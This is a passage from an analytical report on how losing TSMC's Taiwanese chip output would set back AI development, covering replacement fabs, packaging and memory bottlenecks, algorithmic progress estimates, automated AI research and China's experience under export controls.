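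Ordinary growth is also leaving less room for reallocation. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the leading company's compute to grow about 40-fold between early 2025 and the end of 2027, with the world's stock growing about tenfold and the company's share of it about fourfold. His forecast for the stock has been fairly accurate so far. He predicted 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, using a slightly different conversion from Epoch, which later counted about 20 million.

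In a simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, so they have about 80% within five years. If TSMC's supply were cut off then, they could take very little compute from others, and their compute would be set back by almost as much as the world's.

### Training new models or serving customers

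A developer can also move compute from running its products to research. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and running its products. If it had moved half of the product compute to research, research compute would have grown by half, equal to about four months of growth at 3.3 times a year. Moving all of it would have doubled research compute, equal to about seven months of growth, but OpenAI would have had to turn off products with around a billion users.

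Few companies could afford that for long, because the money for research comes from customers and from investors who hope for more revenue. A shortage would also make each chip more valuable for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's chips can produce 3.4 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) each year, while demand grows about ten times. The levels are far less certain than these growth rates. Supply could be 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests, and demand could be 200 million to 4 billion. But the price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch wrote in May, even though deliveries were still growing fast. If deliveries nearly stopped, the price would probably rise much further, and companies would give up more revenue for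 every chip they kept for research.

Older chips are also a poor substitute for new ones in the fastest-growing kind of serving, which is running AI agents that work through long tasks in many steps. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run these agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute measured in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, nearly four-fifths of the capacity for agents is less than a year old. A company wanting to keep its agents running through a cut-off would have to reserve its newest chips for them and leave its researchers with the older ones.

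## How quickly other factories could replace TSMC

TSMC's own factories outside Taiwan would provide the first replacement for its Taiwanese output. Its plant in Arizona already makes silicon for AI chips, but most of the packaging that turns the silicon into working chips is in Taiwan. A chip designer that moved to Samsung or Intel would probably wait two and a half to five years for large deliveries. The world might also need new fabs, and recent ones in the United States have taken nearly five years from the start of construction to volume production. A crisis could shorten some of these times, but a war that closed Korean and Japanese ports would lengthen them.

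### Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made chips in volume on a 4 nm process since late 2024. Apple is getting more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there, the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới reports in *TSMC khởi công giai đoạn mở rộng tổ hợp sản xuất chip*. The fab also makes AI processors. Nvidia showed its first Blackwell wafer made there in October 2025. TSMC (2026) told investors in January that defects at the fab were almost as rare as in Taiwan.

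The fab's volume is much less certain. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, an entry in a minor database, gives 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. Even the low figure would matter for AI. A wafer holds about 60 dies (single pieces of silicon) of the size Nvidia uses. Suppose three-quarters are usable, including those that Nvidia can sell with faulty parts switched off. Then 10,000 wafers a month yield 450,000 usable dies a month. A Blackwell chip contains two dies and equals about 2.5 H100s, so a fab that made nothing else could supply silicon for nearly 7 million H100-equivalents a year. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent rate, it will gain about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The fab could supply about a fifth of that gain, or three-fifths at 30,000 wafers a month.

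For that to happen, Apple and AMD would have to give up all their wafers, and someone would have to package the chips. Nvidia would also be limited to Blackwell for a while, because its successor, Rubin, uses a 3 nm process that the first fab doesn't run.

TSMC (2022) announced that construction of its second Arizona fab had started and that production would begin in 2026. When the US government awarded TSMC a subsidy, the American standards agency NIST gave the date as 2028. TSMC now plans to start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The third fab, for 2 nm chips, will get its first machines in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC hopes to have that fab in volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC broke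 ground on a fifth fab in December 2026 without giving a production date.

These plants will reduce dependence on Taiwan only slowly. About 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona once it finishes every fab it has announced there, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) puts the share of its total capacity outside Taiwan, for all types of chip, at about 20% by 2028. That includes Japan, where TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips from 2028. TSMC is also building 13 more leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan.

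### What Arizona still gets from Taiwan

Packaging is the most urgent gap. A TSMC vice-president says in 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* that the company plans to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona by 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company working with Apple and Nvidia, intends to start production at its Arizona plant in early 2028. SPIL has also announced an Arizona plant.

Until then, AI companies cut off from Taiwan would depend on packaging lines in South Korea, Malaysia and elsewhere, which probably have little spare capacity. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a shortage of the company's packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. Asked about Intel's competing technique, EMIB-T, he said he hoped it would succeed and meet some of the demand.

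TSMC's Arizona fabs also rely on research done in Taiwan. TSMC said on its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it starts each new process in Taiwan because the fab has to work closely with the people who developed it. Taiwanese law also forbids TSMC to take its most advanced process abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. If Taiwan were lost, the Arizona fabs could keep running their existing processes, but TSMC would lose most of the people developing the next one. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, which may eventually reduce this dependence.

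TSMC's Arizona plant has about 3,500 employees, some 4% of the company's workforce. Many suppliers are in Taiwan too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, the full system built around its Rubin chips, depends on 150 Taiwanese partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Packaging in Arizona has a planned date, but TSMC hasn't said when it will open the last fabs at the site, which it describes as an independent cluster once finished.

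### Samsung

Samsung is the closest substitute because it can do every main step itself, making leading-edge processors, HBM and advanced packages. It began mass production on its first 2 nm process in 2025 but has struggled to produce enough working chips.

In April 2026, industry estimates put Samsung's 2 nm yield at 50% to 60% and TSMC's at 80% to 90%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's $37B Texas chip plant installs machines for Tesla production*. By September, CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) put Samsung's yield at about 80%. None of these figures comes from Samsung.

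Samsung's first 2 nm product is a phone processor, and even an 80% yield on phone chips might mean a poor yield on AI chips, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit area. If 80% of one-square-centimetre phone chips work, only 17% of dies eight times as large would be free of defects at the same defect rate. If 90% of the phone chips work, 43% of the large dies would be. Designers recover many imperfect dies by disabling the faulty parts, so the real difference is smaller, but a ten-point gap in yield on phone chips could still become a large gap on AI chips.

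Samsung makes some AI chips, but the four biggest designers still rely on TSMC. The Japanese firm Preferred Networks has ordered AI processors from Samsung, including packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Tesla has ordered chips for its cars, robots and data centres. Broadcom might also order 2 nm chips, but Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, thinks this depends on whether Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, can achieve good yields and steady output.

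Samsung's Taylor fab will be able to start about 50,000 wafers a month. On the same assumptions as for Arizona, that is enough silicon for all the compute the world added in 2026. Samsung was due to begin trial production there in the autumn of 2026 and plans mass production in 2027. But according to CNews, orders from Tesla, Broadcom and Arm may fill the plant for years. About half of Samsung's foundry capacity was idle as recently as the second half of 2024, but its 4 nm line in South Korea has been full since late 2025. An AI company that needed Samsung's capacity in 2027 would have to displace another customer.

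### Intel, Rapidus and SMIC

Intel started volume production on 18A, a process it compares with its rivals' 2 nm, in Arizona in late 2025, mainly to make its own PC processors. Intel also sells an AI chip, Gaudi 3, but TSMC manufactures it. When analysts on TSMC's January call asked about a possible partnership between Intel and Nvidia or Apple, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called Intel a formidable competitor that would need time. Intel may be able to help sooner with packaging, because it could join processors from TSMC's Arizona plant to memory without first learning to make those processors itself.

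Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, has built a plant in Hokkaido. It produced its first trial 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and was aiming for volume production in 2027. It doesn't make AI chips in volume now and hasn't learned to run a large fab on an earlier process. TSMC's second fab in Japan is more likely to supply chips in the late 2020s, but it would depend on engineers and research in Taiwan.

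SMIC already makes AI chips, mostly for Huawei, but it has to make them without EUV machines because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China. Its most advanced chips are therefore roughly comparable with TSMC's 7 nm generation, and making them takes extra steps that raise costs and make defects more likely. Huawei had only about 3% of the market at the end of 2025. Chinese developers are short of chips themselves, so SMIC couldn't replace TSMC for American companies even if both governments allowed it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop firms such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries. That would give SMIC still more domestic customers.

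### Moving a chip to another foundry

Every foundry has its own rules for how narrow wires can be and how close together they can run, and its transistors behave differently from those of other foundries. A chip designer that changes foundries keeps the chip's logic but must replace the small standard circuits it is built from, lay them out again and check that signals still arrive on time. The designer must also replace any parts bought from other firms, such as memory connections, that exist only for the old process.

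The designer then sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Masks, trial wafers and a slow rise in yield follow, as in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list. The designer often has to correct the layout and repeat the trial. The packager also has to adapt its process to the new die, and the HBM has to work reliably with that die.

TSMC estimates that a customer switching foundries would need two to three years to learn the new process and design a product for it, plus one or two years to reach volume production. In July, Wei rounded the total up to about five years. He has an obvious interest in customers believing that switching is slow.

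Tesla's contract with Samsung suggests that a faster move is possible. The two companies signed it in July 2025 for Tesla's AI6 chip and expect volume production towards late 2027, a little under two and a half years later, including a delay of about six months. However, Samsung already made chips for Tesla, and Tesla may have begun designing AI6 before it signed.

Tesla's AI5 chip is an even better test because the company wanted both Samsung and TSMC to make it. Samsung's version reached tape-out by July 2026, with mass production planned for 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). A company that already has a design ready for a second foundry could thus move most of its production there in perhaps a year, if that foundry had spare capacity. Few companies prepare a second design, because doing so takes engineers away from the next chip.

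Packaging and memory could also delay a move. Amkor said in 2025 that it would start packaging in Arizona in early 2028. TSMC began early work on its Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029. Samsung made its first commercial shipments of HBM4, the newest type of HBM, in February 2026, and Nvidia confirmed four months later that it had approved the memory for Rubin. Building a new memory plant takes far longer. Samsung is restarting construction of its P5 plant in South Korea and aims to begin production there in 2029.

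| Step | Best case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign, trials and growth to volume | 2½ years, as with Tesla's AI6 | 5 years, TSMC's upper figure |
| Manufacturing space | None to build, because existing fabs drop other customers | 5 years to build a fab, then up to 2 to raise output |
| Advanced packaging | Just over 2 years, as with Amkor's plant | 3 years, as with TSMC's plant |
| HBM | 4 months to approve existing memory | 3 years for a new memory plant |
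| Total, with the steps running side by side | 2½ years | 7 years |

Companies would redesign their chips while new fabs were being built, so the total time depends on the slowest chain of steps. In the best case, AI companies get large deliveries from a rival foundry after two and a half years, leaving less supply for phone and computer makers. In the bad case, all buyers regain roughly their previous supply after seven years. AI companies could probably outbid most other buyers, so their wait might be closer to the best case if the fighting stayed in Taiwan.

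TSMC is also part of the memory supply. Each HBM4 stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls the memory above it. Samsung makes its own, but SK Hynix buys them from TSMC. SK Hynix has about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4 orders, according to Tom's Hardware. If TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stopped, SK Hynix would need a new base die from another foundry, or buyers would have to rely on Samsung, Micron and older types of HBM.

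### Building new fabs

TSMC had begun construction of its second Arizona fab by December 2022 and will start volume production there almost five years later. Samsung broke ground in Taylor in late 2022 and will also need until 2027. But neither project shows how fast a determined company could build. Work at Taylor stalled through 2024 and into 2025, partly because Samsung had no committed customers, a problem it would not have if TSMC stopped delivering. In Arizona, the building stood finished for about a year before TSMC began moving in most of its machines.

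Experience also speeds up construction. According to Hartware, TSMC has cut the time it takes to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five, after needing up to three years for the first one in Arizona. It expects to go from installing machines in the second fab to volume production in about a year. Together, the two steps would take slightly more than two years for a company that already has a working process, land, permits and staff. TSMC hasn't yet managed that outside Taiwan, and the first year's output would be well below full capacity.

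EUV machines could be the next obstacle. ASML makes only a few dozen a year, and foundries order them long before they need them. An analyst on TSMC's July call mentioned that ASML had just announced more capacity for 2028 and wondered whether TSMC's rivals would take it. In a long cut-off, ASML couldn't deliver to the fabs TSMC is building in Taiwan, so Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own foreign plants could take over those orders. That would help equip new fabs, but it wouldn't replace the machines already installed in Taiwan, which ASML took years to make.

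Staff are harder to redirect than machines, for the reasons Breckenfeld gave. Even TSMC's Arizona workers learned their jobs from colleagues in Taiwan. Intel and Samsung have their own skilled workers, but their processes differ from TSMC's, so a TSMC engineer who got out of Taiwan would need time to become useful at either company.

### What emergency spending could speed up

Companies and governments have already committed a great deal of money to moving chipmaking. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion in July. The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced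 chips by the end of its term in January 2029. Taiwan has said that moving 40% of its chip capacity is impossible.

By the deadline, TSMC's second Arizona fab should have been running for a little over a year, and the third may be just starting. Samsung's and Intel's plants would add to this, so 40% isn't absurd if it counts every advanced chip that Americans buy. But reaching that figure wouldn't mean that the United States could make 40% of its AI chips without Taiwan, because TSMC's packaging plant in Arizona might not be open yet.

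More money could speed up parts of the work. A government could guarantee purchases so that a foundry wouldn't have to wait for customers, as Samsung did. It could also pay phone makers to give up their wafers, and hire several design teams to adapt the same chip to Samsung's and Intel's processes at once. Samsung brought the Taylor schedule forward by a month or two after Tesla's order, which shows that urgency helps, but not how much it would help in an emergency.

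Money helps less with yield. A wafer spends months in the fab, so engineers who change an early step may wait months to see the effect on the finished chips. A richer company can try more changes at once, but each still takes just as long. Samsung, for example, was behind TSMC on yield despite its wealth. Kim's *Samsung gears up for Tesla AI5 chip production* reports that Samsung made an operating profit of 89.4 trillion won, about $60 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, although its foundry and other non-memory businesses still lost money. Samsung has also postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029. If the newer reports of 80% yields are right, it has made real progress, but only after years of work on this type of transistor.

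The Council on Foreign Relations says Taiwanese investment in America may come too late to matter much in the AI race, partly because of local shortages of labour and water. Even if the government used emergency powers to speed up permits and bring in foreign workers, it couldn't produce thousands of experienced process engineers in a year.

### If the war also stops Korean memory and Japanese materials

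All of these estimates assume that factories and ports in the rest of Asia keep operating. SK Hynix and Samsung together supply about 90% of the HBM4 memory for Nvidia's Rubin chips, mostly from South Korea. Micron, the third supplier, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. If shipping stopped at Korean and Japanese ports, as in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, factories in Arizona could still produce processors, but nobody would have the memory to turn them into complete AI chips.

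Japanese companies make more than half of the world's blank silicon wafers and most of its EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which EUV machines print a chip's pattern. If supplies from Japan stopped, American production wouldn't end at once, because some of these companies' plants are abroad and fabs keep stocks. But a foundry can't easily change photoresist, because it has to test the new one and adjust its process or risk losing yield. China could also withhold gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, as it did when its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

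A disruption in 2026 gives some idea of how fabs cope when supplies fail. The war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar exports its liquefied natural gas, and Qatar stopped producing helium. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and keep air away from them, and Qatar had supplied 34% of the world's helium, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported gas, so the disruption threatened TSMC's power supply as well as its materials.

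In April, TSMC said it had helium and hydrogen in stock, was buying both from several regions and expected no disruption in the near term, though some chemicals and gases would cost more. Taiwan's government had secured enough natural gas to last until at least the end of May. The fabs kept working, and in the second quarter TSMC used more of its capacity and earned 12% more revenue than in the first.

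This is good evidence that a large chipmaker can survive the loss of a major supplier for a few months while other suppliers can still reach it. Korean and Japanese fabs might get through a war over Taiwan in the same way if the fighting stayed far away and their ports stayed open. A blockade of Taiwan would be different because it would also keep out helium and gas from America or Australia. In mid-April, Taiwan could promise only about six weeks of gas, including gas on ships that had not yet arrived.

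## Whether AI could advance with few new chips

If replacing TSMC took two and a half to seven years, AI developers would spend much of that time with roughly the chips they already had. They could still make progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model to the same performance with less compute. Estimates of this algorithmic progress range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60 per year, and nobody has measured how much it would slow if compute stopped growing. China is the closest thing to a test, because developers there have had limited access to the best AI chips since 2022.

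### How compute and better methods combine

A developer can improve a model by using twice as much compute or by making its methods twice as efficient. Researchers multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods to get effective compute. If compute grows 3.3-fold in a year and methods become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows about 10-fold.

Models' capabilities tend to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows tenfold, so the contributions of methods and compute are best compared on a logarithmic scale. Better methods multiply effective compute by 3 each year and added compute multiplies it by 3.3, so methods account for ln 3/(ln 3 + ln 3.3), or about 48%, of the yearly advance. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving as before, AI would advance at about 48% of its normal pace. If methods also improved at half speed because researchers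 lacked chips for experiments, AI would advance at about 24% of its normal pace.

These percentages are values of *s*, the fraction of normal speed in the earlier model of delay. If developers wouldn't reach an advance before the cut-off ended, a one-year cut-off would delay it by about six months at 48% and nine months at 24%. A three-year cut-off would delay it by 19 months at 48% and 27 months at 24%. The few chips that still arrived in the 10% case would raise the pace by only about three percentage points.

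With a fixed amount of compute, a developer could still train larger models for a while by shifting compute from experiments to final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. Raising that share to 33% would have made its final runs 3.3 times as large, equal to a year of normal growth, but left about a quarter less compute for experiments. OpenAI could not have repeated such an increase many times.

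### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the need for compute is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text, and fits an equation relating that performance to each model's size, training data and date. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval about 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold improvement each year. It also estimates that 60–95% of the performance gains came from using more compute, and the rest from better methods.

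How well a model predicts text is only a rough guide to what it can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. To measure the effect of extra compute alone, the researchers compared models within each of three Llama families from Meta, where models differ in size but share their training methods. They credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

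The same study also gives a more direct estimate than that range, which looks too wide to be useful. With training compute held fixed, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. Better methods alone would sustain a little over half of the normal pace, close to the 48% in the worked example. The estimates for individual Llama families also differ less on this measure. One implies a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency and another a 20-fold gain, but the pace with fixed compute is 47% of normal for one and 73% for the other. The full range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18% to 91% of the normal pace.

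Other estimates are both higher and lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about four, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that compares several estimates. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 when data and model size are held constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study he led, reconstructs gains of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023.

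The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The paper looks at how little compute later models need to match a capability that earlier models have reached.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of normal pace left if compute freezes |
|---|---|---|
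| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 28% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 38% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 46% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 60% |
| MIRI, catching up only | 60 times | 77% |

The last column assumes compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year and methods would keep improving at their previous rate. The 60-fold estimate is a poor guide to the effects of a cut-off, because a developer catching up can learn from those ahead of it, which the leading developers can't do.

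### Whether better methods need more compute

Gundlach and colleagues give the main reason to expect methods to improve more slowly. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. The largest improvement was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM design after 2017. Together, all the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient at small scale. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total gain to less than 100 times, but Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a gain of 22,000 times over the same period.

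Most of the gap disappears if some methods improve efficiency more when developers use more compute. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, the researchers estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer made training 352 times as efficient. Better balancing model size against the amount of training data made it another 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. If later improvements follow the same pattern, part of the apparently steady progress in methods comes from growing compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on chip supply could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

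The study's largest test models had 29 million parameters, far fewer than current models, so its large efficiency multiples depend on extrapolation. It also covers methods only up to 2023. A cut-off would leave developers with today's level of compute, so they would not have to go back to small models. The study estimates that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017's level of compute, so a developer stuck at that level could still have gained most of the benefit by switching.

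That developer would have had to discover the Transformer first, but early experiments often need little compute. The original Transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model. About half of them could have been developed on eight H100s. The number of calculations used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5 times a year, and on current trends a typical one will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028. That is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

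Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failures and the companies' secret work. Confirming that an idea works in a large model can also take much more compute than the first test. But the margin is so wide that a freeze in compute probably wouldn't stop researchers from finding new methods, though they might find them more slowly.

How much AI progress would slow depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a company's compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

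If total research compute is what matters, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is about 2.6, so companies can easily replace one with the other. If research instead depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the elasticity is about zero, and adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. The data are too limited to show which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and the estimates also assume that every company always kept the same ratio of research compute to training compute.

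Under the second version, a cut-off would slow AI progress less than it first appears. Experiments have to grow in that version because the largest models are growing. If those models stopped growing, the same compute would be enough for as many near-frontier experiments as before.

Methods would probably still improve more slowly, because new improvements get harder to find and research effort would grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. They cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models and that staff numbers grow two- to threefold a year. If compute makes up the other two-thirds and grows 3.3 times a year, freezing it would remove about 70% of the growth in research effort. In their model, algorithmic progress would gradually slow by the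 same proportion, so half speed is a reasonable guess for the pace of progress during a cut-off of a few years, if people still do most of the research.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do a growing share of AI research and development. Anthropic reports that the share of its own research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in the months to August 2026 (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). A better model can start helping with research almost at once, without waiting for a new fab. If each model helped enough in building the next, AI progress could speed up even with no new chips.

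Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, progress would gradually fade if compute and staff stopped growing. But the estimate is rough, and the gain per point has been rising.

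Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, calculate that once AI had taken over all of this research, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Using estimates of how much extra research effort has achieved in the past, they find that AI progress could then become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if nothing else held it back.

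Limited compute might hold back this acceleration. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest it couldn't happen if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say nobody knows whether that is necessary. This requirement would be less of a problem if the chip supply were cut off, because the largest runs would also stop growing. But running millions of AI researchers would take chips that the developer also wants for experiments and paying customers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models the same feedback, leaves the effect of limited compute on experiments and training to future research.

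The date of a cut-off could therefore matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. If a cut-off came before that, human researchers would have to make the improvements with little new compute, but the delay could be much shorter if AI had already taken over most of the research. The gains from automating research might also be narrow at first. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without improving as fast at other work.

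### What happened to Chinese developers

Huawei was the first large Chinese company to lose access to TSMC. In May 2020 the US government barred foundries that use American technology from making Huawei's chips without a licence, and TSMC stopped deliveries in mid-September. Huawei stockpiled chips in the months between. Its next advanced phone processor, made by SMIC on a 7 nm process, did not come out until August 2023. American officials later said that, despite the ban, TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's AI chips, ordered through intermediaries.

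Other Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best AI chips until October 2022, when the US government banned sales of the A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly but were otherwise similar. After the government banned those in October 2023, Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which had plenty of memory but could do far less arithmetic per second. The government halted H20 sales in April 2025, agreed to license them again that summer, and moved in January 2026 to allow sales of the much faster H200.

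*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this kind of rule change could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand additional AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. Chinese companies were still far behind in compute. Epoch estimated that at the end of 2025 all of them together held about two-thirds as much as OpenAI alone was using, not counting smuggled chips and machines abroad.

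Chinese developers said the chip shortage hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He also thought Chinese developers might need four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put a great deal into research. He thought a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

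Yet Chinese models stayed fairly close to the American frontier. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed it by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a seven-month lag is equivalent to having about a quarter of the leaders' effective compute.

### Why China is weak evidence about a worldwide cut-off

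Chinese developers could learn from others who had more chips. Barnett counted 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, only five of them DeepSeek's own, and he thinks even this overstates the Chinese share because developers tend to cite their own work. Most of the rest came from researchers with better access to chips. Chinese companies could also test their models against American ones and learn from the answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' output. In a worldwide cut-off, no developer could benefit from the growing compute of others.

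Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centres outside China, which American rules mostly allowed. Their supply within China was restricted but never stopped, so the seven-month lag is a poor estimate of how far AI would be set back if almost no new chips arrived anywhere. The lag also measures China's distance behind a frontier that kept advancing, which doesn't show how much a cut-off would slow the frontier itself.

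In one way, however, China's position was worse than that of the leading American companies would be in a worldwide cut-off. Several of those companies would each keep more than a million H100-equivalents, far more than any Chinese developer had. If Chinese developers could make useful improvements with so much less, the American companies would probably keep improving their methods.

Besides lacking chips, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (Wu and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026). With so much less revenue, they might have bought fewer chips and hired fewer researchers even without the controls. Part of the lag may therefore come from lack of money, though the controls could also have reduced their revenue by leaving them with less compute to sell.

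### TSMC's investment and the shortage in 2026

The rest of the world already has fewer chips than it wants. Ben Thompson's *TSMC Risk*, published in his technology business newsletter Stratechery in January 2026, argues that TSMC's caution is limiting AI without any blockade or war. TSMC raised its investment sharply in 2021, then kept it roughly flat, with slight cuts in 2023 and 2024. These cuts followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the big cloud companies were by then spending far more on data centres. In their latest results, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all said they wanted more computing capacity than they could get.

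Thompson's best evidence came from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who said he had asked the cloud companies whether electricity would hold them back. They told him they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. TSMC increased its investment by 37% to $41 billion in 2025 and planned $52–56 billion for 2026. But a new fab takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected this spending to add almost no output in 2026, a little in 2027 and a significant amount only in 2028 and 2029.

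Wei also admitted he was nervous, because misjudging demand would be a disaster for TSMC. Most of a foundry's costs are its buildings and machines, which it has to pay for even if customers stop ordering. Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational, but says it passes the risk to the cloud companies, which lose sales when they can't get enough chips. He thinks the cloud companies could make TSMC invest faster only by giving Samsung or Intel enough business to become real competitors.

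His argument overstates the importance of fabs, at least for 2025. Venkat Somala found, in an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production that year, while processor dies did not. More fabs alone would therefore not have produced many more AI chips. TSMC does most of the packaging, so its investment still mattered, but it doesn't make the memory.

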